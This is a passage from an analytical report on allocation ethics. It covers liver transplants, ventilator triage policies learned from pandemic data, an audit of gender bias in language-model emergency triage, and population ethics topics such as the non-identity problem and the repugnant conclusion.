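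The sickest patient may also be the only one who cannot wait for another liver. The table assumes that whoever doesn't get this liver never gets one. Suppose the 25-year-old would instead have an 80% chance of a later transplant with the same benefit, while the 60-year-old would die before another liver arrived. If the 60-year-old gets this one, the expected ages at death are 54 for the younger patient and 71.5 for the older, a total of 125.5, compared with 121.5 if the 25-year-old gets it. A utilitarian who counts whole lives would now choose the 60-year-old. Under maximin, the 25-year-old would still get the liver, because 54 is less than 60. The utilitarian choice changes once the younger patient's chance of a later liver exceeds two in three, though that chance also depends on patients who have not yet joined the list.

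But treating the sickest first can waste livers. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns of futile transplants if a system sets no limit on how ill a recipient can be. Maximin only partly avoids this. It gives no reason to choose the sickest patient if a transplant would do nothing for them, but if it would add one month, maximin ranks that month above nine extra years for someone who could live a year without a transplant. A prioritarian using square roots would choose the nine years.

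The argument for judging how well off someone is by their whole life, as Adler's framework does, is that benefits at one time can compensate the same person for losses at another, as with the painful visit to the dentist. On this view, a person who dies at 30 is much worse off than one who dies at 61, even if the older person is sicker today.

Priority for the young also differs from priority for one sex or ethnic group, because everyone who is old was once young. A lasting rule that favours people at 25 over people at 60 can treat everyone alike over a lifetime. This defence is weaker when the rule is new, because people who are already 60 are disadvantaged without having had priority at 25.

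Maximin over whole lives gives the liver to the patient who would otherwise have the shortest life, who is not always the youngest. Suppose that without a transplant, a 40-year-old will die within a month and a 30-year-old can expect to live another 15 years. The 40-year-old gets the liver, because the 30-year-old can expect to reach 45 without it. Length of life is also an incomplete measure of welfare. A 60-year-old who has been ill or poor since childhood may have had a worse life than a healthy person who dies at 45. A transplant service knows patients' ages but not how good their lives have been, and most people would probably not want it to find out.

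One compromise is to count years but protect patients who are close to death. Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, proposes choosing the patient with the greatest expected benefit, with two limits. The service must be confident enough that the predicted difference is real, and it may not pass over someone at high risk of dying soon for a marginal or uncertain gain. This resembles the floors on individual welfare that Wojtowicz and colleagues use in training language models. But Lin's simulations with American liver patients measure average survival over five years, so they would also leave out a 25-year-old's later decades.

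## Ventilator triage: patients present and patients still to come

Unlike a transplanted liver, a ventilator can be used again once its patient recovers or dies. Giving it to one patient therefore affects people who will need it next week, many of whom are still healthy. A hospital that runs short has to decide whether to count those people as affected parties, and whether patients already on a ventilator keep it when someone with better prospects arrives.

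### Whom each policy counts

Under first come, first served, once all the ventilators are in use, a new patient gets one only when a current patient dies or can breathe unaided. Patients on a ventilator keep it regardless of their own prospects or anyone else's.

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) compare all the patients who are present. The guidelines are voluntary and cover a severe influenza pandemic. Their goal is to save the most lives, and a life counts as saved if the patient survives the present illness, however many years follow. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) describes the adult rules. Doctors assign priority using the SOFA score, which measures how badly a patient's organs are failing, when the patient first needs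 a ventilator and again after 48 and 120 hours. A low-priority patient does not get a ventilator, or loses it if already on one. A medium-priority patient keeps it unless a high-priority patient needs it.

The New York rules take effect only when ventilators run out. Until then, anyone who needs one gets it, even if doctors expect a rush of patients the next day, so expected patients are not on the list. Policies learned from past data can include future patients, either by assigning a value to ventilator time or by simulating new arrivals.

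### One machine and five patients

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator. A patient in the room needs it for 20 days and has a 50% chance of surviving with it. During those 20 days, four more patients will arrive one after another. Each needs the ventilator for 5 days and has an 80% chance of surviving with it. None of the five patients will survive without it.

The first patient gets the ventilator under every rule if the system counts only that patient. If it counts all five, a utilitarian would turn the first patient away, because treating that patient gives 0.5 expected survivors and keeping the ventilator for the other four gives 3.2.

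Maximin calls for a lottery, as it did with the clinic that two towns needed. If the first patient gets the machine with probability p, their chance of survival is 0.5p, and each later patient's is 0.8(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.615, which gives everyone about a 31% chance of survival. The other rules can also use lotteries if each person's entry is their chance of survival.

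| Rule and list | First patient gets the machine | First patient survives | Each later patient survives | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule, first patient only | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Maximin, all five | 61.5% | 31% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Nash, all five | 20% | 10% | 64% | 2.7 |
| Prioritarian (square roots), all five | 3.8% | 1.9% | 77% | 3.1 |
| Utilitarian, all five | 0% | 0% | 80% | 3.2 |

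The maximin lottery gives up more than half of the expected survivors. Its odds would also be the same whether there were one later patient or forty. The Nash rule's odds do depend on that number, and with forty later patients it would give the first patient the ventilator one time in 41.

The later patients might not come. If each arrives with probability q, keeping the machine free saves 3.2q people on average, which is more than 0.5 when q is above about 16%.

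How the hospital describes people who are not yet ill also matters. Suppose the four later patients will come from a city of a million people, and nobody knows which four. If the list contains every resident, each has at most a four-in-a-million chance of dying for lack of this machine. The patient in the room is then by far the worst off, and maximin gives them the machine for certain. The utilitarian total is the same under both descriptions, because the expected number of deaths does not depend on how many people share the risk.

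### A rule that changes with the shortage

Hospitals normally treat the sickest first, but many crisis guidelines switch to treating those most likely to survive. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, turn this switch into a formula. An allocation's score is a weighted average of the mean survival chance and the lowest one. In the simplest version, the weight on the lowest chance equals the score itself, which works out as

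score = mean / (1 + mean − minimum).

The better things are going overall, the more the worst-off patient matters.

Suppose a ventilator doubles anyone's chance of survival, from 20% to 40% for a weak patient and from 40% to 80% for a strong one. With one machine and one patient of each kind, treating the weak patient scores 0.40 and treating the strong one scores 0.38, so the weak patient gets it. If there are two weak patients and one strong one, at least one weak patient goes without, so the lowest chance of survival is 20% whoever is treated. Treating the strong patient then scores 0.33 and treating a weak one scores 0.29, so the strong patient gets the ventilator.

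Echenique and colleagues assume a fixed population, so the formula does not specify whether today's calculation should include a second weak patient who is due tomorrow. Including that patient changes the hospital's choice from the weak patient in the room to the strong patient.

### Policies learned from pandemic data

A hospital can take later patients into account without listing them, by requiring a minimum number of expected survivors per day of machine time. In the case with five patients, treating the first yields 0.025 expected survivors per day, and treating each later patient yields 0.16. If the hospital sets its minimum between these figures, it will refuse the first patient and accept the others.

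Grand-Clément and colleagues used penalties of this kind in 2021. Their data covered 807 COVID-19 patients on ventilators at the Montefiore hospitals in New York between March and May 2020. Tracking every patient's condition at once would have taken too much computation, so their model follows one patient and assigns a penalty to each outcome. The penalty is 100 for a death and 1 for a survival, and both rise by 10% with each further period on the ventilator. The penalty for a death after doctors have refused or removed a ventilator is two-thirds of that for a death on one, which makes the model more likely to free the ventilator. The model represents other patients who might need it only through these penalties.

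They represent later patients rather crudely. The model's last period covers everything beyond 120 hours, so a 20-day stay has no higher a cost in the model than a six-day stay. On these figures, the cost in the invented case is about 61 for treating the first patient and about 67 for refusing. The model would therefore select treatment, which lowers the expected number of survivors by 2.7.

The researchers then tested whole policies in simulated shortages, assuming that 99% of patients without a ventilator would die. The real hospitals never ran out of ventilators, but 543 of the 807 patients still died. With 180 ventilators, the average results were as follows.

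| Policy | Deaths | Deaths due to the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Learned decision tree | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Learned policy with no limit on complexity | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The decision tree is simple enough for doctors to check. It excludes patients with a SOFA score of 11 or more at first assessment and 10 or more at reassessment. The New York rules did little better than first come, first served, partly because their initial exclusions were worse than random. More than 40% of the patients excluded at first assessment would have survived with a ventilator, compared with 32.7% under random exclusion.

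*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023) counts later patients as separate parties. The study used data from 11,773 intensive-care admissions between 2020 and 2023, all of patients who had received ventilators. Its program learned by trial and error in a simulated hospital, where about 12 new patients a day arrived with the medical histories of real past patients. The program earned a point for each patient who went home alive and lost a point for each who died.

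The program also discounted future points by 5% a day, so a patient who goes home in two weeks counts for about half as much as one who goes home today. Such discounting is routine in these programs, but in a welfare rule it gives later patients less weight. It would not change the verdict in the invented case, where the discounted count of survivors is about 1.8 for the later patients and 0.2 for the first.

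The researchers compared policies on admissions they had not used to train the program, with 40 ventilators for a peak demand of 85. The table below gives survival as a percentage of the number who would survive with no shortage. The last column is the lowest rate at which any ethnoracial group received ventilators, divided by the highest.

| Policy | Survival | Lowest group rate ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|
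| Lottery | 75.2% | 96.9% |
| Decision tree | 76.2% | 94.4% |
| Youngest first | 77.2% | 86.4% |
| SOFA score, as in New York | 80.9% | 92.4% |
| SOFA score, other illnesses and age | 82.0% | 90.7% |
| Learned policy | 84.8% | 86.9% |
| Learned policy with fairness penalty | 85.4% | 95.2% |

The decision tree in this table is a version of the earlier one that also uses age and body mass index. It saved hardly more lives than a lottery, which supports the warning by Grand-Clément and colleagues that their method needs new data for each new patient population. All the figures assume that patients without a ventilator die immediately. In a variant that allowed ventilators to be reassigned daily, the learned policy's lead over the SOFA rule fell from 2.8 to 1.9 percentage points when only half of those patients were assumed to die.

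The fairness penalty compares the mix of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients among those who receive ventilators with the mix among those who need them. Without the penalty, the learned policy gave ventilators to 84% of White patients who needed them and 72% of Black patients who did. Adding the penalty changed the rates to 83% and 80%, respectively.

The system counts survival patient by patient but measures fairness with one rate for each of four groups, much like the group rules in model training. A policy could avoid the penalty by giving a group's ventilators to the members who benefit least, because the penalty depends on how ventilators are allocated, not on who survives. The data also include 775 admissions of patients outside the four groups, who count towards survival but apparently not towards fairness.

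*Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) takes a similar approach. It reports that a policy did considerably better when it included learned values, called potentials, based on patients' blood types, than when it used only the present match. It leaves fairness to later research, for which it suggests maximin with demographic groups as the units.

### When the score depends on gender

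Two patients with the same condition can get different treatment even when rates are equal between groups. Researchers can test for this by changing a patient's personal details while keeping the medical facts the same.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five language models on records from a Boston emergency department. Each model rated patients' urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (least urgent). The researchers made 9,346 pairs of descriptions, each pair with one woman and one man, and gave each patient a first name to match. Age, complaint, vital signs and medicines were the same within a pair. The researchers decided beforehand that chance could explain different scores in up to 5% of pairs.

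| Model | Scores differed | Scores differed with name, age and gender removed | Woman rated less urgent ÷ man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Every model exceeded 5%, but the third column shows that gender was not always the reason. Without the personal details, the two versions are identical, yet three models still gave them different scores about as often as before, or more often. Nemotron-3-Super's ratings depend largely on chance.

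The last column is better evidence, because random changes should go both ways equally often. Out of every 1,000 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent in about 82 and the man less urgent in about 38. For chest pain, the counts were 91 pairs against 10. In a further test that changed the stated gender but not the name, the ratio for this model was 1.57. Changing only the name, within the same gender and race, gave a ratio of 1.02.

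Anonymity can fail before any welfare rule runs. Suppose a woman and a man have the same chest pain, but the model puts her at level 3 and him at level 2, the more urgent level. Each has one entry, and a rule that treats the most urgent patient first will start with him. If the two exchange medical records, he still goes first. The rule is anonymous because it uses only the numbers, but the numbers already depend on gender. Changing the unit to households or days of life would not help, because the new entries would rest on the same scores.

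Larger units can even hide the problem. The shares of women and men who received DeepSeek-V3.1's two most urgent ratings differed by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the 5-point limit that Young and Matthews set for groups. Among patients with the same rating, women and men were also about equally likely to be admitted to hospital. This may not show that gender helps the model to predict who needs care, because doctors decide whom to admit and their decisions may reflect the same bias.

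Some of the bias probably comes from human records. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a model to imitate recorded triage decisions at a hospital in Bordeaux. On balance, it rated the female version less urgent in 1.1% of pairs, and a similar model for the Boston data did so in 2.2%. On the same scale, the figures from the audit of five models are about 1.7% for Gemini-3-Flash and 4.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The gap disappeared when Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained their model on text that did not reveal the patient's sex.

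An instruction to ignore gender was much less reliable. It raised the share of pairs with different scores from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano and hardly changed DeepSeek-V3.1's ratio. Removing name, age and gender brought that ratio to 1.00, but the model then agreed less with the human ratings, perhaps because age is medically relevant. Another option is scoring each patient both as a woman and as a man and combining the answers, which treats the two versions alike whichever gender the model favors.

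### Taking a machine away

In the main experiments by Li and colleagues, patients kept a ventilator for as long as they needed it. When the researchers let each policy reassign ventilators daily, survival rose under all of them, from 80.9% to 87.9% for the SOFA rule and from 85.4% to 90.5% for the learned policy with the fairness penalty. Doctors also know more about a patient once treatment has begun. Grand-Clément and colleagues found that after 48 hours of ventilation, every policy was better at identifying patients who would die despite treatment than it had been at the start.

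The main argument for withdrawing a ventilator is that doing so can save more lives. Another is that arriving first is largely luck, since someone who caught the virus a week earlier does not need the machine more. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that ethicists generally regard removing a ventilator as morally equivalent to not offering it, though removing it may distress the staff more.

The main argument against withdrawing a ventilator is that doctors have a duty to the patient they are already treating. Powell, Christ and Birkhead's *Allocation of Ventilators in a Public Health Disaster* lists this duty to care in New York's original framework, along with a duty to use resources well. The framework still allowed withdrawal. Grand-Clément and colleagues argue that there may be no ethical justification for removing a patient if the guidelines save hardly more lives than first come, first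 served. In their simulation, the New York rules saved two or three more lives.

Reassessment also favours people who recover quickly. A complaint published by the NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group, argued that the New York guidelines would exclude many disabled people because underlying conditions can slow recovery. People who live permanently with a ventilator are at even greater risk, because they will always need it. The Hastings Center's *New York State Task Force on Life and the Law Ventilator Allocation* describes how the Task Force's views on these patients changed over the years.

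German law used to forbid doctors to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Critics on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that this ban made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant, presumably because in a long shortage nearly every machine is already in use. In November 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court published an order striking down the triage law, which, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), infringed health workers' occupational freedom. The court held that the federal parliament had no power to pass such rules, as the federal and state disability commissioners explain in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), but it did not decide whether such withdrawal is right. The commissioners want the states to agree on uniform protection, and the Deutscher Behindertenrat (2025), a disability council, fears that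 a patient's protection will now depend on where they live.

These disputes are mostly about two patients already in the hospital. Taking a ventilator from one patient for another who is only predicted to arrive is harder to defend. The patient on the ventilator will probably die without it, while the other may never come. If the present patient has a 50% chance of surviving with the ventilator and a single expected patient would have an 80% chance, removing it raises expected survival only if the second patient is more than 62.5% likely to arrive. But someone who will fall ill next week is already alive and has just as much to lose, even though no doctor has met them.

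A hospital that allows withdrawal can usually avoid this choice by waiting. In the invented case, it can start the first patient on the ventilator and move the machine when the next patient arrives. If all four later patients come, the expected number of survivors among them is still 3.2, and if nobody comes, the first patient keeps a 50% chance. Removing the machine earlier makes sense only if moving it takes time, for instance because the later patients will be at another hospital. If withdrawal is banned, the hospital can't wait, and it can protect the four only by refusing to put the first patient on the ventilator.

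Forecasts of who will benefit can also repeat past neglect. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that giving some patients fewer resources can make the data show less benefit for them, which then seems to justify giving them less again. A hospital that seldom gave ventilators to one group would have few records of that group recovering, and might see little reason to keep a machine free for them.

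## People who exist only if a certain choice is made

Some decisions affect which people will ever exist. A family-planning programme changes how many children people have, and an energy policy that lasts for decades changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. The list of affected parties then depends on which option someone chooses. This is different from a decision about the patients who will need a ventilator next week or the people who will open an account on a platform next month. The hospital or company may not know who they are, but they are already alive whichever option it chooses.

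The philosopher Derek Parfit did the most to make people whose existence depends on a choice a subject of study. In *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), he distinguishes three kinds of choice. A same-people choice does not affect who will ever exist. A same-number choice affects who will ever exist but not how many people. A different-number choice affects how many people will ever exist.

### Later people who will exist anyway

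Future people who will exist whichever option is chosen are no harder to count than present people. Suppose someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. If the person had buried the glass, the same child would still have existed and would have walked through unharmed. The child has a welfare level under each option, so any of the rules can include the child without modification.

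Some economists would still give the child less weight by discounting later effects at a fixed rate per year. Parfit points out that at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. (The learned ventilator policy discounted at 5% a day.) He replies that distance in time matters no more than distance in space. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and hits a stranger can't excuse the harm by saying the stranger was far away. Later effects are often harder to predict, but an analyst can account for that with probabilities, without giving the people affected less weight.

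### The non-identity problem

Each person grew from one particular egg and sperm. If a couple conceive a month later than they otherwise would have, they will have a different child.

*Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit, 2017) compares two women. Ruth is pregnant, and without a painless treatment her child will die of a disease at 40 instead of living to 80. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at 40. If she waits two months, she will have a healthy child who lives to 80. Refusing the treatment would be much worse for Ruth's child, but conceiving now would not be worse for the child Clare would have. That child's 40 good years would be well worth having, and if Clare waited, a different child would be born instead.

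Most people still believe that Clare should wait, and the difficulty of explaining why is called the *non-identity problem*. We can't explain it by saying that waiting would be better for "her child", because that phrase refers to one person if she conceives now and another if she waits. Parfit compares this shift to a general who always ends up on the winning side by changing sides whenever he is about to lose.

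The problem grows with the scale of the decision. In Parfit's *Depletion* case, a community uses up certain resources, which makes life slightly better for two or three centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. By then, nobody alive would have been born under the alternative policy, because the two policies lead to different marriages and conceptions. Parfit asks how many people today would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. If the later lives are worth living, depletion is not worse for anyone who ever lives.

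Who is affected may depend on which option is chosen. Saying that a decision makes someone's life go better or worse requires comparing their welfare under two options, and someone who exists under only one has no second level of welfare to compare. Parfit thinks it is defensible either to claim or to deny that people benefit from being brought into existence. On the first view, the people who live after depletion are affected, and they gain from the policy that impoverished them. On the second, the policy neither benefits nor harms them. Choosing conservation would raise the same problem about a completely different set of people.

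One reply is that Clare violates her child's right to a decent start. But suppose a third woman, Sarah, can only have children who will die at 40. Most people think it is permissible for her to have one. Clare would treat her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so if Clare acts wrongly, the reason must involve the other child she could have had. Another difficulty is that the child might later waive the right. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a politician who welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* because his own mother had been 14 when he was born. His early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive and happy to waive any right he had to a better start.

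Philosophers also disagree about how much it matters that nobody in particular is worse off. Suppose a health service can afford only one of two screening programmes. The first would cure a disability in the unborn children of 1,000 pregnant women a year. The second would find 1,000 women a year who can avoid having a child with the same disability by postponing conception for two months. Parfit thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile, since either would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. On what he calls a two-tier view, the second matters less because it doesn't make any particular child better off. David Boonin goes further and argues that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one, though he admits this is hard to believe when an energy policy's waste kills tens of thousands of people 500 years later.

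The rules in this report handle same-number choices well if the list for each option includes everyone who would exist under it. Clare's options then produce two lists of equal length, one with a life of 40 years and one with a life of 80. If the extra years are good, the utilitarian and prioritarian rules favour waiting. Because all the rules are anonymous, it doesn't matter whether the two entries belong to the same person. Anonymity helps less when the lists have different lengths.

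### Two households and three more people

In the two-household example, policy X gives the person living alone 5 and the four family members 9, 9, 9 and 1, while policy Y gives the person living alone 9 and each family member 4. Suppose X also creates three future people, each with a welfare level of 2, and every person has one entry.

| What the rule compares | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
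| Total | 39 | 25 | X |
| Average | 4.875 | 5 | Y |
| Total above a critical level of 3 | 15 | 10 | X |
| Total above a critical level of 5 | −1 | 0 | Y |
| Total for people who exist either way | 33 | 25 | X |
| Sum of square roots | 16.48 | 11 | X |
| Average of square roots | 2.06 | 2.2 | Y |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | Y |

Before the three newcomers were added, total and average welfare both favoured X, because the two measures always agree when the number of people is fixed. In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about when one population is better than another, Greaves stresses that a rule for a fixed population leaves open how to compare populations of different sizes. A designer who has chosen utilitarianism therefore still has to decide how much value an extra life adds.

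### What an extra life is worth

The total view is the ordinary utilitarian sum, except that the number of people, n, can differ between options. An extra person at welfare level u adds u to the total, regardless of who else exists.

This makes the zero point of the scale important. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, follows the usual convention, in which a life at zero is neither better nor worse for the person living it than a life without any experiences. When the number of people is fixed, a utilitarian can subtract 5 from everyone's score without affecting the choice. Here, doing so turns 39 and 25 into −1 and 0, and Y wins. A system that adds up scores on a scale from 0 to 10 therefore treats a life at 0 as neutral, whether or not its designer intended that.

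The Nash rule has a related problem. In the household food experiments, its advantage was that doubling one person's scores never changed which division had the highest product. But with the three newcomers, changing the unit of measurement can change the result. The products are 29,160 for X and 2,304 for Y, but if we divide every score by ten, they become about 0.0003 and 0.023, so Y now has the higher product.

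The average view divides total welfare by the number of people, so adding someone improves the outcome only if that person's welfare is above the existing average. This leads to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 10. Adding ten people at 5, who are glad to be alive, lowers the average to 7.5. Adding one person at −5, whose life is not worth living, lowers it only to about 8.6, so the average view ranks that option higher. Parfit notes that if the average covered only the people alive after a decision, killing everyone except the most ecstatic would count as an improvement, so a sensible version includes everyone who ever lives.

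Critical-level views subtract a constant c from each person's welfare before adding:

(u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c).

An extra life then improves a population only if it is above c. In the example, X wins if c is below about 4.67, and Y wins if c is above that. This view too can rank adding a miserable life above adding lives with positive welfare. If c is 5, ten extra people at 4 count as −10, while one extra person at −4 counts as −9. Lowering c makes such cases less troubling but brings the view closer to the total view and its problems. *Critical range* views replace the single level with a band. According to *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, an extra life within the band makes the new population neither better nor worse than the original, nor exactly as good.

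### Counting only people who exist either way

All three formulas assume that an extra happy life can be a reason to act, and many people reject this assumption. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who is "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Theories based on this idea are called person-affecting views.

The thought is hard to turn into a rule. It can't mean that a world with an extra person is exactly as good as the same world without them. If it did, adding someone at a welfare level of 5 and adding the same person at 100 would both be as good as adding nobody, and so as good as each other.

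A more promising version changes the membership rule to include only the people who will exist whichever option someone chooses, and then applies an ordinary welfare rule to them. In the example, that leaves five people, and X wins by 33 to 25. The three newcomers count neither for X nor against it. If their lives were at −3, Y would win by 25 to 24 on the total view, but X would still win on this one. Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives are not neutral about creating miserable ones, so they usually add an exception for lives below zero. They then have to explain why bad lives count and good ones don't, which is difficult.

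This rule is not anonymous among everyone who might live. Suppose that under X, two of the family members at 9 swap welfare levels with two of the newcomers at 2. The eight welfare levels are the same as before, but the five people who exist either way now have 5, 9, 2, 2 and 1, which total 19, so the rule switches to Y.

The verdict can also depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose option A gives Ann 6 and Ben 1, while option B gives Ann 5 and Ben 9. If these are the only options, both people count and B wins by 14 to 7. Now add option C, in which Ben is never born. Because Ben is now missing from one of the options, only Ann counts, and A beats B by 6 to 5. Greaves uses a case with this structure to argue against the view.

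In another version, people have a complaint if they exist and could have been better off, and the best option is the one with the smallest sum of these shortfalls. Under X, the single person falls short by 4 and the family's worst-off member by 3, a total of 7. Under Y, three family members fall short by 5 each, a total of 15. The newcomers have no complaint because they exist only under X, so X ranks first. But suppose there were a third policy just like X, except that the newcomers got 6. They would then fall short by 4 each under X, bringing its total to 19, and Y would rank above X.

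The main objection to both versions is the non-identity problem. If two policies lead to entirely different future populations, nobody exists under both, so nobody could have been better off under the other policy. Both versions then rank a future in which everyone flourishes as equal to one in which everyone barely gets by. Without an exception for bad lives, they also rank it as equal to one in which everyone is in agony. Some philosophers avoid this result by calling populations with different members incomparable, but that doesn't help anyone who has to choose between them.

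In 1984, Parfit concluded that the solution had to be impersonal, meaning that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. He later called this a bad mistake, and shortly before his death in 2017 he was instead defending a "wide" person-affecting principle, under which bringing people into existence can benefit them.

### The repugnant conclusion

The total view avoids the problems of the average and person-affecting views, but it famously implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. For example, ten people at level 100 have a total of 1,000, while 1,001 people at level 1 have a total of 1,001, so the second population counts as better. In general, if n people live at level u, a population at a tiny positive level e has a higher total once it contains more than n × u/e people.

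Parfit stated the result for ten billion people with a very high quality of life and called it the *repugnant conclusion*. He remarks that the greatest mass of milk might be in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop. He accepts that nobody could face this choice in practice, because no real stock of resources would produce the most happiness when spread so thinly. But he thinks it is a fair test of a principle, because it is easy to imagine a great many lives that are barely worth living.

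A rule that favours the worse off makes it easier for many people with low welfare to outweigh a few with excellent lives. If a prioritarian adds the square roots of welfare levels, the ten people at level 100 count for 10 × √100 = 100, and each person at level 1 counts for 1. So just 101 people at level 1 outweigh the ten excellent lives, though their total welfare is barely a tenth as much.

| Welfare level in the large population | People a utilitarian needs | People a square-root prioritarian needs |
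|---|---|---|
| 25 | 41 | 21 |
| 1 | 1,001 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 100,001 | 1,001 |

Holtug (2007) calls this the super-repugnant conclusion in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*. It follows because the function gives the most weight to the first units of welfare in any life, and a new life consists partly of first units. Using nine units to create a person at level 9 adds 3 to the sum of square roots, while using them to raise an existing person from 16 to 25 adds only 1. The rule therefore ranks creating someone above giving the same welfare to a person who is already fairly well off. *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism* examines the charge that prioritarians must welcome spreading welfare over more people, each of whom gets less.

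Holtug nevertheless defends the rule, largely because of what it implies about bad lives. The square root has no real value below zero, so this example uses the function 1 − e^(−u/10), which is also concave and equals zero at zero. A life at −10 then subtracts about 1.72, while a life at 10 adds about 0.63, so it takes nearly three such good lives to make up for one bad one, whereas on the total view one would be enough. The total view also implies that 201 people at −1 are collectively worse off than ten people in torment at −20, a verdict the prioritarian reaches only when there are 608 people at −1. Holtug thinks that people drawn to prioritarianism should care more about this case than about the original one. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't make the choice of 101 dull lives over ten excellent ones easier to accept.

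Holtug also considers giving priority only to people who exist either way, and counting everyone else's welfare without extra weight. This avoids the super-repugnant conclusion when the two populations have no one in common. But it can rank outcome B at least as high as A, C at least as high as B, and yet A above C.

The other rules mostly escape the conclusion in its original form. The average view ranks the small population higher because its average welfare is 100, while the large population's is 1 however large it gets. With a critical level of 5, adding people at level 1 makes the outcome worse, though 951 people at level 6 would still outweigh the ten at 100. *Variable value* views, a compromise that Greaves describes, multiply average welfare by a number that rises with population size but never passes a ceiling. If that number is n/(n + 100), the ten excellent lives score about 9.1,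 and people at level 1 can never score more than 1. For large populations, however, variable value views behave much like the average view and can make adding misery the better option in the same way.

Even the average view can produce a similar result. Suppose 1,000 people have already lived, all at −1. Adding ten people at 100 would bring the average to exactly 0. Adding 1,001 people at 1 would bring it just above 0, so the average view prefers adding the 1,001, as does the total view. In *Repugnant conclusions*, Spears and Budolfson dispute the common belief that only a few rules, such as total utilitarianism, lead to such results.

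### Maximin and extra people

Maximin can be extended to different-number choices by comparing the lowest entry in each list, however long the lists are. It then avoids the repugnant conclusion, because it ranks the population whose lowest level is 100 above the one whose lowest level is 1.

Maximin treats any extra person below the present minimum as a loss, however good that person's life is. If ten people live at 100, adding someone at 99 lowers the minimum by one, so maximin ranks the larger population as worse. It also ranks one person at 101 above ten billion people at 100.

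Under maximin, adding people who are above the minimum makes no difference. In the two-household example, the three newcomers at 2 make no difference to X, because the family member at 1 is still the worst off. They would make no difference at 200 each, or if there were a billion of them. The same is true of bad lives. If one person somewhere lives at −50, creating a million people at −49 does not make the outcome worse under maximin.

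Leximin is designed to use information that maximin discards, but it needs a further rule to compare lists of different lengths. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 4 and 9, and an option adds a third person at 6. A program that compares the sorted lists place by place, starting with the worst off, finds a tie at 4 and then compares 9 with 6, so it ranks the larger population lower. Under that rule, nearly every extra person counts as a loss, because each moves better-off people further down the list.

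### An impossibility theorem

Parfit hoped that somebody would find a theory that solves the non-identity problem and avoids the repugnant conclusion. He called it Theory X. Several philosophers and economists have since proved that no theory can meet various lists of modest-looking requirements. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, does so without requiring a theory to avoid the repugnant conclusion. His five conditions are roughly as follows, each with a view that fails it:

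1. If two populations are the same size, everyone in the first is equally well off, and all of them are better off than anyone in the second, then the first is better. The rule that counts only people who exist either way fails this when the populations have no one in common.
2. There is some number of people, perhaps a very large one, such that a slight gain for one other person does not justify reducing that many from excellent lives to barely good ones. Maximin fails this, because when the one person is the worst off, it favours the slight gain however many others lose.
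3. It is no worse to lower one well-off person slightly if this raises enough much worse-off people to the same level. Geometrism, which the philosopher Theodore Sider devised as a counterexample and not as a serious proposal, fails this. It counts the best-off person's welfare in full and each further person's at a steadily shrinking fraction.
4. There is some number of people with bad enough lives such that adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living, however many. The average view and critical-level views with a positive c fail this.
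5. There is some number of excellent lives, and some number of terrible ones, such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living. The total view fails this, and so does its prioritarian version.

Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all five. He shows the total view's failure himself, and the other failures follow from the formulas. An example for the total view is the choice between ten people at 100 and a population in which 1,000 people suffer at −100 and another 101,001 live at 1. The totals are 1,000 and 1,001, so the total view prefers the second population. Arrhenius calls this the *very* repugnant conclusion, and someone who accepts the original version might well reject this one.

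Greaves mentions theories that resist the proof by questioning its assumptions about the welfare scale, allowing some populations to be incomparable, or letting the ranking of two options depend on what else is available. But one cannot avoid the problem by refusing to rank outcomes and talking only about right and wrong acts, because there are parallel theorems about what one ought to choose.

### The 2021 statement

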